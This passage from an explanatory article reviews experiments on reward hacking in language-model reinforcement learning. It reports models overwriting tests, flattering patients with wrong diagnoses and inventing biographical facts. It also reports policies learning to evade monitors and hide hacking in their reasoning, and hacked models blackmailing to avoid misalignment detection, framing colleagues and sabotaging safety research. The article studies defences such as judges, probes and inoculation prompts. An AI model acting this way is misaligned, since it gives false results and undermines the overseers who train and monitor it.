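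The researchers simulated monitors with 90%, 70% and 50% accuracy by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. More accurate monitors led to less hacking and better performance on the real task. They then tried two realistic monitors, a judge model (Qwen3 235B) and a probe of the policy's internal activity. When either was used as a plain penalty, the policy still hacked in most runs. The runs with the probe finished slightly below the untrained model's performance.

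The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than realistic monitors that were at least as accurate before training. Random errors give the policy no pattern to learn, whereas training against a real monitor can teach the policy to evade it. A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor predictor of the policy's final performance. On a fixed set of examples, the judges Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 were 85.7% and 85.2% accurate, but the policy's final performance was 12.7% with Qwen3 235B and 19.4% with GLM 5.1.

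The strength of the penalty also matters. Penalties failed to stop hacking when their weight was low or the monitor rarely fired. Heavier penalties suppressed hacking better but could dominate the reward. In the harshest setting, the penalty grew with the monitor's score and had twice the weight of a correct answer. In 40% of those runs, the policy ended up producing only incorrect responses.

Even when Wong and colleagues used correct labels to screen out every hack, four of ten runs learned to hack. They defined a hack as overwriting the tests without solving the problem, so responses that did both stayed in training and earned full reward. The policy therefore still learned to overwrite tests. A monitor that flags every attempt to overwrite the tests would avoid this, but it would also drop some correct solutions.

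In a preliminary round of the coding experiments, with three runs per setting, penalties and screening both matched or exceeded the performance of training with the loophole closed when labels were perfectly accurate. These methods therefore don't have to reduce capability. With imperfect monitors of equal accuracy, performance averaged 2.3 percentage points higher under screening than under penalties. But hacking rose above 20% in four screened runs and only one penalised run. A developer who expects many false alarms may still prefer screening, since it does less harm to correct answers.

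A probe trained on examples of the exact exploit did much better than one trained on general deception. Wong and colleagues built this probe from the outputs of three hacked runs, and it suppressed hacking when they repeated those runs and in seven new ones. However, training such a probe requires examples of the exploit, which a developer could often use to find and close the loophole.

### Monitors for sycophancy and invented facts

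Two other tasks tested whether the coding results hold when there is no test function to overwrite. In the first, Qwen3-4B answered patients' medical questions. Each question ended with a suggested diagnosis that was wrong half the time. An answer that matched a physician's earned a reward of 1.0, and a wrong answer that agreed with the patient earned 0.5. The policy learned to agree with patients even though correct answers earned more.

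In the second task, the model wrote short biographies of famous people. It earned reward for the number of factual claims, the share of them that Wikipedia supported, and the quality of the writing. The loophole was a doubled weight on the number of claims. Without a monitor, the model raised its detail score from 0.30 to 0.96 by inventing facts, and the share of supported claims fell from 23% to 11%.

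Wong and colleagues then improved the monitors by making them more sensitive and training on easier problems. They also switched to more capable judges and used the probes to screen instead of penalise. The table shows how much hacking fell compared with unmonitored training.

| Task and monitor | Plain penalty | Improved method |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, probe | no reduction | 22.4 points |
| Medical, judge | some reduction | 23.2 points |
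| Biography, probe | no reduction | 9 points |
| Biography, judge | no reduction | 86.2 points |

Both improved monitors reduced medical sycophancy to the level seen in training without the loophole. Compared with unmonitored training, performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe and did not change with the judge. The probe achieved this even though, at the threshold used, it wrongly flagged about 48% of the non-hacks in a separate set of answers. Screening could apparently discard many honest answers without teaching the policy to avoid giving them.

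The biography task is harder to interpret because false details still raise the researchers' overall performance score, which was 1.46 for the hacked model and 1.25 for the model trained with the improved judge. Accuracy is a better measure of how much capability was lost with the defence. The improved judge stopped the hacking, but Wikipedia supported 32% of the model's claims, compared with 49% when training had no loophole.

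### Making honest work pay more

Raising the reward for honest attempts can partly replace a monitor. When Wong and colleagues used easier coding problems, which the untrained model solved 49% of the time instead of 20%, only 60% of unmonitored runs hacked, and hacking began 70 steps later on average. Performance on the same test problems was about four points higher. Giving partial credit for each test passed, however, made no significant difference to when hacking began.

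Easier problems also change how often correct answers appear and what the model can learn from them. Wu and Tang isolated the effect of scarce honest reward more directly by capping how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. They trained Phi-4-mini (about four billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B on LeetCode problems where the model could rewrite the tests. Lowering the cap from 50 to 10 made successful hacking take over sooner in both models.

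In their runs, both models tried to rewrite the tests from the first step, but the models' own programs failed the rewritten tests. After about ten steps they mostly went back to solving the problems, and at around step 25 they returned to hacking with tests that checked nothing. This happened in all five runs of each model. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama, which solved fewer, still returned to hacking. A low hacking rate early in a run may therefore be temporary, and limiting how much the policy samples would not make reward for honest solutions any less scarce.

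### Restricting sampling or changing the reward

Wu and Tang also used the same signal both to restrict what a policy samples and to change what it learns, which allows a fairly direct comparison of the two approaches. To find the signal, they wrote pairs of sentences that differed mainly in whether someone took a shortcut. In one pair, a worker either closed support tickets without fixing the problem or fixed it properly. They averaged the difference in the model's internal activity within each pair to get a *shortcut direction*. It distinguished hacks from other rollouts well, although none of the sentences were about programming.

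One defence, *generation-time suppression*, limits exploration by removing this direction from the model's activations while it writes a rollout. Advantage modification uses the direction to change only the reward, not how the rollout is generated. It either multiplies the reward as described above or subtracts an amount that grows with z. Another comparison used a penalty from Claude Haiku 4.5, which judged whether each rollout seemed to exploit the evaluation.

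All figures below are percentages. Wu and Tang measured pass@1 on LeetCode problems without access to the tests. The fourth column comes from separate runs with the loophole closed throughout.

| Method | Phi-4-mini hacking | Phi-4-mini pass@1 | Phi-4-mini pass@1, loophole closed | Llama hacking | Llama pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 1.2 | 15.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Generation-time suppression | 72.3 | 6.1 | 12.6 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
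| Judge penalty | 31.6 | 8.1 | 15.0 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Advantage modification, subtracting | 64.8 | 4.2 | 12.7 | 47.8 | 3.0 |
| Advantage modification, multiplying | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |

Multiplying the reward led to much less hacking and better programming than suppressing the same signal in the policy's writing. For Phi-4-mini, however, subtracting from the reward reduced hacking only slightly more than suppression did, and pass@1 was lower.

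The runs with the loophole closed help to separate the loss caused by a defence itself from the loss caused by the hacking it fails to prevent. With the multiplying version, Phi-4-mini finished 3.2 points below its score from full training with the loophole closed. Only about 0.2 points of that come from the defence itself, since it lowered the score by that much when there was nothing to exploit, and the other three probably come from the hacking that remained. With suppression, the total loss is 9.1 points, about 2.6 of them from the defence itself. This split is only approximate, because Wu and Tang attribute the differences between methods in the runs with the loophole closed to chance variation on the test set.

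The multiplying version gave similar results on newer models. On Qwen3-4B, hacking fell from 79.0% to 18.1% and pass@1 rose from 11.5% to 20.1%. On Qwen3-8B, hacking fell from 75.2% to 16.0% and pass@1 rose from 14.0% to 24.5%.

It is not entirely clear why the method works. As described, the shortcut score comes from the last token of the prompt. Every rollout in a group has the same prompt, so their scores would all be equal and the method would do nothing. The score presumably comes from the response instead. When α is 2, the formula also removes a correct solution's entire reward if its score is even slightly above average. Surprisingly, this did little harm in the runs with the loophole closed. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access to the tests would generally be easier than their method. Its main use would be against exploits that a developer can't block so simply.

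### When learned hacking spreads

Cheating on tests matters more if it changes how the model behaves elsewhere. In 2025, an Anthropic team led by Monte MacDiarmid reported that models that learned to hack coding tasks became more likely to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious users. This is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to much broader bad behaviour. If this happens reliably, preventing even a modest amount of hacking could be worth some loss of reasoning ability.

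In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found the same effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and described possible exploits in the prompt. They then tested the trained models in unrelated situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect its misalignment. In another, it was a trading assistant that could gain influence by framing a human colleague. Only the runs that learned to hack became more misaligned.

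Results from other models are less consistent. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models to hack and found some extreme cases of misalignment, but no consistently high rate across their tests. One Olmo 7B run framed the colleague in 65% of trials, while its rates on the other three tests were between 2.5% and 5.5%. Comparable Olmo 7B runs without a loophole also drifted slightly towards misalignment, which makes it harder to attribute the change to hacking.

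These experiments also give limited support to using a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. With one style of hint about the exploits, Olmo 32B's average misalignment score was 8.6% without the penalty and 4.4% with β = 0.1. In another comparison, however, Olmo 7B scored 4.0% without the penalty and 4.3% with β = 0.02. The penalty also made models more likely to hide hacking in their written reasoning, so some of the apparent benefit may come from misalignment being harder to detect.

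Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found almost no broader misalignment after training Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on varied coding tasks with many different exploits. Both models learned to hack and also hacked on some new tasks, mainly other programming ones. Their misalignment scores stayed near zero on the tests from Anthropic's study, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training.

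Both models did develop emergent misalignment when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on insecure code. One possible explanation they give for why reward hacking did not have the same effect is that training on many different exploits teaches a model a collection of tricks, while repeating a few teaches it to be a cheat. Another is that they never gave the models documents about reward hacking, which may teach a model to associate it with a malicious character. Their training may also have been too short or poorly tuned. Hacking can lead to broader misalignment, but nobody can yet reliably predict when it will.

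### Permitting the exploit in the prompt

Inoculation prompting tries to prevent this spread without preventing the hacking. Developers use training prompts that permit or even request the exploit, then remove the permission when they deploy the model. The idea is that a model may learn to be dishonest in general if it cheats against its instructions, but with permission it only learns to do what the prompt allows.

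In Jose and Stastny's experiments, the prompt described hacking as acceptable in that setting. The models still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to hack. *Countdown-Code* tested whether the hacking itself persists. With a sentence added to the training prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B exploited the loophole in nearly every response. When the experimenters removed the sentence, hacking almost disappeared.

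That result shows that the method can stop a habit from carrying over, but not that the models learned to solve the puzzles. Once every rollout in a group hacks, the group provides no training signal. Even before that point, successful hacks reinforce cheating instead of the intended skill. Jose and Stastny's experiment can't measure this loss of learning, because honest solutions would normally fail its incorrect tests. The low accuracy of the inoculated models in Zhao and colleagues' coding comparison is consistent with such a loss.

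The benefit of inoculation also varies between studies. Golechha and colleagues tried six prompts on Olmo 7B, ranging from a ban on hacking to a request for it. The model learned to hack with all of them, and learned fastest when the prompt asked it to. Inoculated models had the highest rates of misalignment on two of the misalignment tests. These runs used a KL penalty of 0.02, and the researchers later suspected that such penalties reduce misalignment, so the comparison may understate the benefit.

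Yudelson and Ivanov tried the reverse by telling their models in extreme terms never to hack. If breaking a rule teaches a model to be dishonest, this prompt should have made misalignment worse. Hacking fell briefly and then recovered, but misalignment did not increase. This is evidence against the simple version of the theory, although the models had already learned to hack before the prompt was introduced and never mentioned the prompt in the responses the researchers read.

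A more serious objection is that the bad behaviour may remain and return when a prompt resembles the one used in training. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this with supervised fine-tuning in *Conditional misalignment*. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, inoculating it with a system prompt that told it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without a system prompt, the inoculated models almost never called themselves Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. With the training prompt restored, the inoculated models did so close to 100% of the time. Even a prompt telling them never to adopt unexpected characters produced the behaviour in a substantial share of responses.

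Reinforcement learning may be less vulnerable because the model learns from its own responses. To approximate this, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write obviously false answers to trivia questions and then trained it on them. When given the exact training prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of unrelated questions, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. When the prompt was only similar to the training prompt, the model trained on its own answers showed no misalignment. However, training on its own answers did not substantially help Qwen3-32B in a related test.

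In ordinary use, people often mention tests to a coding agent or tell it to make them pass, and either wording could resemble an inoculation prompt. *Countdown-Code* checked the model only with the permission to hack removed, which would not reveal whether such wording brings the hacking back.

### Shaping motives instead of actions

Some alignment researchers make a broader case for methods like inoculation, arguing that developers should pay less attention to which actions a policy explores and more to which motives it learns. A *motive* here means an internal feature that influences behaviour across many situations. The term does not imply that the model has feelings or conscious desires.

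The argument for motive shaping rests on the fact that reward depends on what the policy does, and many motives can lead to the same action. A model might pass a test because it cares about helping the user, because it wants a high score or because it has learned a habit. Training reinforces all of these equally, although they may lead to very different behaviour later. A developer could therefore encourage a better motive without taking away any reward. If the developer instead blocked a rewarding action, training would reward the policy for getting around the block. If motive shaping worked, a developer could train a model on tasks with undiscovered loopholes without making it dishonest elsewhere.

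Jose and Stastny provide some evidence that this kind of shaping is possible. They trained Llama on about 19,000 invented documents that associated reward hacking with *consequentialism*, the view that outcomes determine whether an action is right. When the model later learned to hack, it also gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Learning to hack did not have this effect on a model that had not seen the documents.

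But the same method failed when Jose and Stastny used it to prevent misalignment. They trained the model on about 56,000 documents describing reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model adopted this view in its answers and defended it when challenged. After it learned to hack, however, it was more misaligned than hacking models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Jose and Stastny suggest that creating a new association is easier than breaking the existing one between cheating and bad character. They tested only one model, and a larger or more specific set of documents might work better.

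This failure points to a problem with the argument itself, because if many motives produce the same behaviour, a developer can't confirm from good behaviour that the model has the right motive. The model's statements can't confirm it either, since Llama expressed the intended belief and still became more misaligned. Testing the model in very different situations helps, but Dubiński and colleagues' results show that such tests can easily miss the prompt that would expose the problem.

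It is also hard to shape a model's motives without affecting its actions. An inoculation prompt changes how the model interprets the exploit, but it also makes the exploit more likely to appear in the rollouts. Any effect on later behaviour could come from either change. In this respect inoculation is the opposite of limiting exploration, since it makes the exploit appear sooner and accepts the hacking to limit its wider effects.

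A model with good motives still has to learn the task. If overwriting the tests earns more reward than solving the problem, and the model believes this is permitted, it has little reason to practise programming. Shaping a model's motives may prevent a flawed training run from making it dishonest, but the model will learn to reason better only if honest attempts earn more reward than the exploit.
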